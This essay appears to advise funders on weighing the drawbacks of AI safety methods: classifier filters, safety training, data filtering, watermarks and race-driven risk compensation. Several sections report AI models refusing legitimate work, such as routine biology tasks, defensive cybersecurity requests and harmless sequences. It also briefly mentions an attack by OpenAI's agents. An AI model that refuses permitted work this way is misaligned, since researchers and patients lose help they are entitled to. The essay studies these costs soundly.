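A safety method can meet the strictest standard of evidence and still not be worth having, because its drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. It can make a system slower, less useful or more demanding of computing power, and it can reduce people's privacy or their freedom to use open models. A funder may not know how large these drawbacks are. For example, it may know that a filter stops nine in ten people who ask for help poisoning someone, but not how many nurses with legitimate questions about drugs the filter also turns away.

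Funders can name every goal a method affects, measure the effect on each with current models, find out who bears each loss, and only then compare the losses with the gain in safety. A funder that starts with the comparison will weigh whatever the applicant chose to measure.

Results from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, illustrate how much the choice of goals matters. They trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to recognise and refuse harmful requests. They define the performance cost as

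cost = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

By that measure, the model lost little usefulness. One small model's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average on safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8. But the measure leaves out refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. The refusal rate on those requests rose from 4.7 to 47.7 per cent, or to 22.3 per cent when the researchers added harmless examples to the training. Sun and colleagues report these refusals separately, but a funder that had asked only for the reasoning score would have missed this larger loss of usefulness.

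### Filters on dangerous requests

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that screen conversations with its chatbot Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) reported that they needed 23.7 per cent more computing and caused Claude to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations. They also cut the share of bypass attempts that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The refusal figure is based on only about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent.

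The later version works in two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes, checks every conversation with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier that needs more computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with three earlier ones.

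| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one second | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, expensive classifier second | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the extra computing fell from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent, which fits the table, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 is 0.8. Its claim that refusals fell by 87 per cent is weaker. The company compares the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the original study, but the first generation refused only 0.073 per cent in the newer comparison, so the fall there was about a third. The final design also refuses 14 more requests in every 100,000 than the two-classifier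 design, which the company accepted in return for an eightfold cut in computing and fewer weaknesses. Some of the refused requests will have been dangerous, so there are fewer wrong refusals than the table suggests. All the figures come from the company that sells the model, and a funder would want an outsider to repeat the tests.

Filters against weapons interrupt few people because few ask about anything close to weapons, so an average over all traffic hides a heavy loss in one profession. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that requests fell back to the weaker model on roughly 8 per cent of tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable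 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the general release by weeks or months. The company's August update cut biology interruptions by about 85 per cent, mostly on everyday health and teaching questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model remained unusable for professional biology and drug development.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine biology tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. The systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues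 think the companies' filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen", while the real hazards lay in attached data files. They don't claim that an ideal system would accept every routine task, because some of that work could be misused too. But a filter that refused tasks indiscriminately would look accurate if its supplier reported only refusals of hazardous tasks.

The gain from greater caution can also be too small to detect. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8 per cent of toxin sequences, compared with 76.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The margins of error overlap, so Sonnet may be no safer than Opus. But Sonnet also refused 37.6 per cent of harmless sequences, compared with 6.6 per cent for Opus, a difference well outside the margin of error.

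Weapons filters are becoming less burdensome, but safeguards in general may not be. OpenAI monitors every use of tools by its model Astra outside the company and describes the computing power this takes as significant, according to *Exstill* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that its newer cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did.

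### Safety training of reasoning models

Safety training changes the model, so any loss of usefulness appears mainly as wrong answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples in two ways. One set contained long reasoning about the request, and the other contained a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. They tested the model on mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful requests.

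| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so almost its only drawback was lost accuracy. Training on short refusals made the model very safe but less accurate than it had been before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this way of building models.

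Later work has weakened that conclusion. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the examples did damage because other models or people had written them, which pulled the trained model away from its own way of reasoning. They had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. In a smaller model, training on the original short refusals cut average accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent, while training on the rewritten ones cut it only to 48.7. The safety score was 99.5 per cent with the originals and 96.3 with the rewritten ones. The improvement varied a lot with the examples, and on another set rewriting recovered only 3.4 points of accuracy. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of the loss to a similar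 mismatch, and reduces it by concentrating the training on the words where the model decides whether to comply.

Sun and colleagues attack the problem in the mathematics of training. Each training step changes the model's internal numbers in some direction. If the direction that improves safety would undo some of the reasoning, they remove the conflicting part. With s for the safety direction and r for the reasoning direction, the corrected safety direction is

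s′ = s − (min(0, s·r) / |r|²) r

where s·r is negative when the two conflict. If s is (−1, 2) and r is (1, 0), then s·r is −1 and s′ is (0, 2). The model still takes the two steps towards safety but not the one step against reasoning. The protection is approximate, because the calculation is exact only for very small steps. When the researchers left the correction out, a mathematics score fell from 93.1 to 90.6 and a coding score from 33.7 to 32.5, so it explains a modest part of their result.

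One recent experiment found no loss of usefulness. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes replacing 5 per cent of a model's training material with material on good conduct and comparing the result with a model trained on the same computing budget. The model given the conduct material scored 76.2 per cent on hard science questions, against 71.5 for the comparison model, and 30.5 against 23.4 on a coding benchmark. Here that removes the worry about lost performance but raises the one about capability spillover. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that one must fall as the other rises. Measured effects range from a gain to a loss of more than 30 points, so a funder can't use a standard figure. It needs scores for the model the applicant will use, from before and after training.

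### Removing hazardous material from training data

Developers can also keep a model from learning dangerous facts by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for material related to biological threats. The filter first flags documents that contain suspicious terms. A classifier trained on expert-labelled examples then reviews the flagged documents, so that fewer harmless ones are removed.

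An invented example shows how much the second stage helps. Suppose a collection of 100 million documents contains 20,000 hazardous ones, and the list picks out 19,000 of these along with 2 million harmless documents. Deleting everything on the list would remove 105 harmless documents for each hazardous one. If the classifier then flags 95 per cent of the hazardous documents on the list and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the developer deletes about 18,000 hazardous and 100,000 harmless documents, or between five and six harmless documents for each hazardous one. That is about 0.1 per cent of the collection. But if the collection has a million documents on biology and most of the wrongly deleted documents are among them, the model loses nearly a tenth of its biology documents. A general knowledge test would hardly show this, so the funder should ask for separate results on ordinary biology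 and medicine.

The published evidence on cost is mostly qualitative. Bengio and colleagues list high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as the main difficulties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experiments are expensive and slow, because the effect appears only after a model is trained on the filtered data. A funder that wants a reliable estimate will therefore have to pay for training runs, and computing time may be more useful to applicants than cash.

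Bengio and colleagues also find that data filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This is a drawback for funders because removing a broad field takes away more useful knowledge. One way to limit the loss is to offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes. Developers could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing material, without starting again from the beginning. This works for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Biologists using openly released models would have to accept the gaps. For those models, though, data filtering has an advantage over request filters, because the protection is in the model itself and remains when people copy it.

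### Watermarking

A text watermark slightly changes the odds with which a model picks its words, so that the right software can later detect a statistical pattern. It tends to harm quality more when the model has fewer suitable words to choose from, as in arithmetic. According to *WaterSearch* (2025), early tests found little effect on fluency, but later ones found worse results in short texts, in reasoning, and in passages where only a few words would fit. *Look It Up* (2026) reports that an AI judge rated watermarked and unmarked text about equally, although the watermarked text was somewhat less predictable to a language model. Those tests used reviews and social media posts, which can be worded in many ways, so they are poor evidence of how a watermark would affect a tool that drafts prescriptions.

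Designers also have to balance reliable detection, secrecy and resistance to editing, aims that *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes as in tension. For a funder, the false alarm rate is often the most important number. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 500 of which students produced with a watermarked chatbot. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would accuse 450 students correctly and 95 wrongly. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would accuse nine or ten wrongly.

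A watermark's risk to privacy depends on what it contains. A simple one only marks text as machine-made. *Look It Up* describes a kind that hides a message of several bits, and 20 bits are enough to tell a million accounts apart. If a developer put account numbers in the watermark, police could use it to trace a fraudster's letters, but a hostile government could also use it to find a dissident. A funder can pay for the technique on condition that the message identifies the model and never the user. Relying on watermarks could also discourage openness. Most current methods need control over the model's choice of words, so people who run a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. A government that relied on watermarks would therefore have a reason to prefer closed models.

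### Who bears the loss

A safeguard may most hinder people who are doing safety work themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an authorised competition in defending computer systems. Three models refused 12.2 per cent of them overall, with rates ranging from 6.6 per cent for an open model to 19.5 per cent for the one most focused on safety. The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of similar requests without them.

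The same thing happened in a real emergency. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' material, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. To estimate the value of openness, a funder can find out how long defenders would need to get an adequate substitute for an open model, what it would cost, and whether they would have to send sensitive material to an outside company. A method that works only on closed models scores better if defenders can get a waiver within an hour than if they need a month.

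Funders could support only methods that make refusals visible to users, since otherwise neither users nor researchers can count them. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI without telling users when this happened. After complaints, it made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined its filters to respond to new threats.

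### Paying for better methods or for the cost of existing ones

Some of the methods available at a given time are worse than another method on every goal. The rest form the frontier, where switching methods to gain on one goal means losing something on another. Sun and colleagues compared seven reasoning models, including the original without any safety training, which is enough to draw a small frontier. The safety score is the average of two tests with harmful requests.

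| Model | Harmless requests refused | Safety score | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 | Yes |
| Original model | 4.7% | 51.7 | No |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1 | Yes |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 | No |
| SAVeR², without them | 47.7% | 99.0 | Yes |
| R1-Act | 49.3% | 78.8 | No |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 | No |

A funder should never pay anyone to use a method below the frontier, since a better one sacrifices less helpfulness. The choice among the three methods on the frontier depends on how much the funder values safety relative to helpfulness. Sun and colleagues rank the models by harmonic mean, an average that weights safety and helpfulness equally and falls sharply if either score is low. Their own second version ranks first. With a plain weighted average, SafeChain would overtake it if safety had less than about 36 per cent of the weight.

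Public money can pay developers to choose a safer point on the frontier, or pay researchers to find a method that moves the frontier. Suppose a developer spends £100 million a year on computing for its chatbot. Anthropic's first filters would cost that developer £23.7 million a year, and the current ones about £1 million. Subsidising the first filters could cost the public £23.7 million a year for each developer of that size. A £10 million research programme with a 50% chance of finding the cheaper design would save about £11 million on average in its first year, counting only one developer.

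Anthropic found the cheaper design and paid for the research itself, which weakens this argument. Developers pay for computing, so they already have a reason to reduce it. They have less reason to reduce losses to other people, such as a biologist whose request is refused or a patient whose conversation is stored, so public research money adds more there. Paying firms to bear an existing cost makes sense when the danger is urgent and a cheaper method is years away. Cheaper safeguards may also encourage developers to release models sooner, and a funder has to estimate that effect separately.

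Research in one area can make a safety method from another cheaper to run. The cheap probe, for example, grew out of Anthropic's interpretability research, which few people would have classed as work on making filters cheaper.

### Three rules for comparing gains and losses

Under a net-benefit rule, the funder assigns a monetary value to every gain and loss, adds them up and chooses the project with the highest total. Under a weighted-score rule, it scores each project on each goal, say from 0 to 100, weights each score by the goal's importance and adds the results. Under a floor rule, it limits the harm allowed to each goal and rejects any project that exceeds a limit, however large the gain elsewhere.

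The European Union uses a floor in its taxonomy, which classifies economic activities to steer investors towards sustainable ones. Under a 2020 regulation, an activity qualifies only if it contributes substantially to at least one environmental objective, does no significant harm to any of them, and meets technical criteria set by the European Commission. A large climate benefit therefore can't make up for significant harm to another objective.

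In 2022 the Commission admitted certain activities in nuclear power and fossil gas, despite protests from environmental campaigners and dissent within the Commission, as SpaceDaily reports. Austria sued with Luxembourg's support, while nine other countries backed the Commission. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the judges accepted that nuclear power causes almost no greenhouse gas emissions and that low-carbon alternatives can't yet meet demand continuously and at sufficient scale. For gas, they accepted an approach that cuts emissions in stages while keeping supplies secure.

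The court's treatment of harm is more instructive for other funders. It held that the Commission had taken sufficient account of accidents and radioactive waste and didn't have to demand more protection than existing rules provide. It also allowed the Commission to leave out uranium mining and enrichment, sabotage and war, and found Austria's argument about droughts too speculative. EREF (2025), a federation of renewable energy producers, called the ruling a "blank cheque for gas and nuclear". Its members compete with both, but its complaint about how much discretion the Commission has is fair. The court found that the Commission had stayed within its powers, which is a much weaker conclusion than saying that nuclear waste does no significant harm. On the same day, the court sided with the Commission in two more taxonomy cases, on bioenergy and wind power, according to Linklaters' *EU General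 Court upholds Commission’s classification of nuclear energy and natural gas*.

A rule that no AI safety project may significantly harm privacy would run into the same disputes. A filter company could argue that obeying data protection law is enough, that its contractors' labelling of flagged conversations is a separate activity, and that a future leak is speculative. A funder could accept all three arguments under the court's reasoning about nuclear power. A funder that wants a firm minimum standard for privacy has to express it as a number, list which suppliers and later uses count, and decide whether existing law is sufficient before the first bid arrives.

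### A case in which the rules disagree

In this invented example, a health service wants a filter for a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a year with patients. Three suppliers each offer one for £1 million a year. The first filter blocks a lot and stores every conversation. The second blocks less and stores only what it flags. The third stores nothing, so its engineers can't learn from past mistakes and it catches less.

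| | Broad filter | Narrow filter | No-records filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per year | £10m | £7m | £5m |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 100,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Conversations stored | 10 million | 50,000 | 0 |
| Net benefit | **£6.0m** | £5.6m | £3.4m |
| Weighted score | 50 | **79** | 66 |
| Meets a floor of no stored conversations | No | No | **Yes** |

The net benefits assume that each wrongly blocked conversation costs £20, roughly the price of a call to a nurse, and each stored one costs 10p. The broad filter's net benefit is therefore £10 million less £2 million for blocking, £1 million for storage and £1 million for the supplier, which leaves £6 million. The scores weight safety at 50 per cent, usefulness at 30 and privacy at 20. Preventing £10 million of harm scores 100 for safety. Usefulness falls from 100 to 0 as the number of blocked conversations rises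 to 100,000, and privacy falls from 100 to 0 as the number stored rises to 10 million.

Each rule leads to a different supplier, but some of the choices are firmer than others. The broad filter wins on net benefit only while a blocked conversation costs less than about £25, or a stored one less than about 14p. Nobody knows these costs that precisely. The narrow filter's lead on the weighted score is much more secure. The broad filter would overtake it only if the weight on safety rose from 50 to about 75 per cent, and the no-records filter only if the weight on privacy rose to about 97 per cent, with the other two weights kept in proportion in each case.

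The result depends on the scales as well as the weights. If the usefulness score fell to 0 only at a million blocked conversations, the broad filter would score 90 instead of 0, and it would win once the weight on safety passed about 60 per cent. A panel that sets the weights but leaves the scales to a consultant therefore lets the consultant make much of the decision.

The first two rules give different results only because they put different money values on blocked and stored conversations. With weights of 50 and 30, the panel treats 100,000 blocked conversations as equal to £6 million of harm, or £60 each, three times the official £20. By the same arithmetic, it values a stored conversation at 40p, four times the official figure. Knowing this, the panel can discuss whether £20 or £60 is nearer the truth, and it could ask patients.

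By ruling out the narrow filter in favour of the no-records one, the floor gives up about £2.2 million a year to keep 50,000 conversations out of storage, or £44 for each. That may be right for medical conversations, since nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis and the patients never agreed to the risk, but it would be hard to defend for questions about opening hours. A floor of 100,000 stored conversations would admit the narrow filter, which would then beat the no-records filter under both of the other rules.

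## Estimating how support changes developers' speed and risk-taking

The comparison of the three filters assumes that the chatbot's developer changes nothing else after adopting one. But a developer with a better safeguard may release a stronger model, or release the same model months sooner, because doing so is now less dangerous. Economists call this tendency to take more risk in response to a safety measure risk compensation. Even when a method works exactly as its inventors promised, risk compensation can cancel some or all of its benefit, or leave the overall risk higher than it was without the method.

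### A developer deciding how far to go

Suppose a developer can improve its model in steps, each of which puts it further ahead of its rivals and earns it £1 billion. Each step also carries a chance p of a disaster that would destroy the company, including an existing business worth £40 billion. If it takes n steps, its expected value in billions of pounds is

(40 + n)(1 − p)ⁿ

When each step carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the developer does best to stop after about ten steps, because the expected loss from an eleventh would exceed the gain. The total chance of disaster over ten steps is 18 per cent. A publicly funded method then halves the risk of each step to 1 per cent.

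| Situation | Steps taken | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the method (2% a step) | 10 | 18% |
| After it (1% a step), same behaviour | 10 | 10% |
| After it, with only 15 worthwhile steps available | 15 | 14% |
| After it, with no limit on worthwhile steps | 60 | 45% |
| After it, if the developer wrongly believes the risk is 0.5% | 160 | 80% |

With no limit on steps, disaster becomes more than twice as likely even though the method works perfectly. This result follows from several assumptions, most of which a funder can check.

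A safety method can raise total risk only if the developer is holding back because of the danger and has a lot to gain from going further. If the developer was already moving as fast as its chips and staff allowed, a safer step couldn't make it any faster, so the method would only reduce the risk. In the example, total risk would also stay below its original level if there were 20 or fewer worthwhile steps. Passenger aviation seems to be like this, since an airline gains little by flying recklessly even in a very safe plane.

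The size of the effect depends on how much the developer has to lose. A developer without the £40 billion business would take about 50 steps before the method and 100 after it, and its total risk would stay at roughly 63 per cent. The increase in the table occurs because a cautious company becomes less so.

The example also assumes that the developer takes more steps in total, rather than the same steps sooner. If the developer were going to take exactly 20 steps either way, halving the risk of each would cut the total risk from 33 to 18 per cent, however fast it took them. Moving faster would then do harm only if it made each step more dangerous, for instance by leaving less time to study one model before training the next.

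### How rivals respond to a subsidy

Worrying risk compensation can occur without any competition, but competition often exaggerates it, according to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. The announcement introduces an interactive version of safety-performance tradeoff models and draws on works including *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and four co-authors.

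In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of rival states, the effect of safety improvements depends on which technology they make safer. If competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making them safer. A method that protects systems companies will release anyway is therefore a better choice for funders than one that removes companies' reason for withholding a riskier system.

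A subsidy can also lower the price of computing, which developers need for safety and capability alike. In the model that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built to study this, each developer buys computing and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning the race, and safety. With X for the computing spent on each, performance P and safety S are

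P = B × (X for performance)^β

S = A × (X for safety)^α × P^(−θ)

S is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an S of 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

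When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is less than α/β and more likely if θ is greater. Suppose α and β are both one half, and cheaper computing leads every developer to double both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding disaster are then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is one half, odds of 9 rise to 10.7, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90 to 91.5 per cent. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 6.4 and the chance to 86.4 per cent. A general tax break for rented computers, like the one OpenAI wants, could therefore help or harm safety depending on θ, which nobody has measured well.

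A discount for only one developer can also do harm, especially when it is modest. It either narrows the gap between the developer and its rival or pushes the rival to cut corners to catch up. If the discount is so large that no rival can compete, the winner no longer needs to hurry and can put a great deal of effort into safety, so the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 per cent. This assumes that the reward for winning is fixed. A developer that wanted powerful AI as soon as possible for its own sake would keep hurrying.

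Funders can't afford to end the race this way, so they need to know who should get a smaller discount. Jensen and colleagues tested a 50% discount when one developer was twice as productive as the other. If safety gets considerably harder as performance rises, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one, because it takes some pressure off the leader. If safety gets harder still, subsidising neither is best. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better.

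Subsidising the more careful company works reliably only if its rival believes that safety takes almost no effort and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the companies' beliefs differ less, the subsidy may increase the rival's risk-taking more than it reduces the careful company's. If the careful company is instead the one that expects a disaster to be worse, subsidising the less careful company is often better, because the careful one won't give up much safety to keep up.

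Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the equations for many sets of values, but did not prove them in general. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that price changes alone are not an especially promising way to improve safety. Discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably be much better.

Earlier work supports attaching conditions. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) modelled rewards for developers who follow safety measures. In several scenarios, the rewards sped up development while developers continued to choose the safe option. A funder should therefore consider whether developers keep following safety measures as they speed up, rather than count every increase in speed as a loss.

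*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence, which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In this model, dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises existential risk. Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of companies.

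Above a critical number, companies race even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. With fewer companies, extra resources may improve safety because developers can pursue both speed and safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The researchers also think a cautious public project could encourage private rivals to be more careful. A subsidy may therefore do harm if it helps new companies enter the race, but good if it goes to existing ones.

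### How much of the gain a race might cancel

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a race between three laboratories that each start with 50 per cent of their computing in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent in serving customers. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way.

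Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both numbers are judgements. The figures below come from a model calibrated to them and are not forecasts. Gan's papers are preprints, and Gan used an AI model to help derive the algebra and write the simulations.

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces danger at every later stage, so a laboratory that slows down reaches each stage better prepared. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, a running total in which 0.12 corresponds to a catastrophe probability of about 11 per cent. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers that total by at least 0.083. If the three laboratories chose one pace together, they would accept the same delay for a reduction as small as 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from competition for commercial leadership, and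 a little from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates.

When safety research becomes more productive, less danger remains, so another month of delay removes less of it. Laboratories therefore speed up, which cancels part of the safety benefit.

| Productivity of safety research | Computing in capability research after labs adjust | Risk if labs kept their old shares | Risk after labs adjust | Share of the gain lost |
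|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | none |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

In this model, risk compensation offsets 26 to 34 per cent of the gain from better safety research, so the research is still well worth having. But less productive safety research also makes the laboratories race faster. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, they put 95 per cent of their computing into capability research and the risk rises to 89 per cent, because they learn too little from a month of delay to make waiting worthwhile. The baseline lies near the point where delay is most valuable to a racing laboratory, so a funder can't assume that the offset would be the same from another starting point.

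Forcing every laboratory to raise its safety share has a similar effect. When the share goes from 5 to 25 per cent, capability research rises from 50 to 75 per cent and the risk falls to 53.6 per cent. Interpolating from the table suggests the risk would have fallen to about 46 per cent if capability research had stayed at 50 per cent.

The laboratories in that case leave no computing for customers, which they can do only because the model omits their income from customers. Real companies need to sell services, so they would probably be less able to offset the rule this way. The same simplification affects the table's last row.

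One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one laboratory almost stops capability research, the others slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what a rule holding all three to the same very low level would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible commitments, and expect competitors to respond by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize for winning is large relative to what a company would be worth anyway, and by speeding up if it is small.

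### Minimum shares of computing for safety

Some researchers want a rule that reserves computing for safety. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of computing for safety research and for customers, and a monthly ceiling on risk. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI voluntarily promised 20 per cent of its computing to safety but did not keep the promise. Anthropic estimates that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety, based on rough labels it applied for one week.

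*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studied such rules for a single regulated laboratory. The starting figures are the same as in the racing model, but no rival responds, so the gains below don't account for other companies speeding up. The regulator caps customers' losses at 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received in the 18 months.

Within that limit, a constant safety share of 14.8 per cent of computing, taken entirely from customers, lowers the risk from 75 to 57.7 per cent. Starting with more than a third of computing in safety and returning to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability lowers it to 51 per cent. Early research is more valuable because its results protect every later stage. It also deprives customers of less, since the company has less computing and weaker models to offer them at the start.

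A regulator would have to choose the share before knowing how safety research will turn out. Gan tested constant shares against 13 possible versions of the technology. In the ten versions where safety research didn't also advance capability, the risk was at most 0.28 percentage points higher when the share was chosen in advance than when it was chosen with full knowledge. When safety research did advance capability, the difference could be 5.9 points under the same limit on customers' losses.

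If safety research also speeds up capability, the rule delays progress less and costs customers less than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have required more safety. Knowing in advance whether this spillover was present would have removed the 5.9-point loss entirely, while knowing whether safety research was weak would have removed none of it. That is a reason to pay for spillover tests before setting a share, although Gan assumed that such tests are free and always right.

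A rule setting a minimum share should also specify where the computing comes from. Taking it from capability research slows development, while taking it from customers does not. In Gan's baseline, taking it from capability research loses less value once that research uses more than about 64 per cent of computing. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but those uses include free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent. The better source also depends on how much customers value the last unit of service they lose, which is a judgement.

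### The climb argument

Some philosophers think safety work could be harmful even without a race. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will help her climb higher first, so giving it to her turns a broken ankle into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

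1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. They exempt ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time. They present the argument as a puzzle and discuss three kinds of reply.

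Optimists reject the first premise and say safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety needs precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI strengthens our defences as fast as the threats, a temporary imbalance could be enough for disaster.

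Those answers support a high chance of failure better than they support certainty, and that difference can determine whether a safeguard is worth having. Suppose that a weak system is certain to fail and kill 10,000 people without a safeguard, but with one it could fail only later, killing a million. The safeguard reduces expected deaths if the chance of the later failure is below 1 per cent. If the later failure would kill 100,000, the safeguard reduces expected deaths whenever the chance is below 10 per cent. The argument against such safeguards is therefore strongest for systems whose potential for harm is growing very fast, and weaker where a later failure would be only somewhat worse.

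Others, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, object to judging everything by the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack much larger. The climber's case is different because her fall ends the climb. If developers would carry on after a small AI disaster, preventing that disaster saves lives without causing more harm later.

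Cappelen and colleagues reply that a small disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one, and that AI which seems safe may attract more funding and become dangerous sooner. The paper has no evidence on how often people react in either of these ways. Holists can also argue that a more serious first failure would teach people more, or that the benefits of AI outweigh even a high risk. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that we could apply the lessons quickly enough and think the benefits are too speculative to rely on.

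Supporters of mitigation want to limit the damage when a failure comes, as a net would for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues think large disasters are much harder to contain than to cause, and that mitigation may also delay failure. But they accept that some measures are good at both delaying failure and limiting the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help a climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be a good idea overall.

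The third premise is the most practical one for a funder to address, because it holds only if developers use the added safety to build more powerful systems. A funder can prevent this by supporting safeguards that come with a firm limit on how powerful the systems can be.

### Evidence from older technologies and from AI

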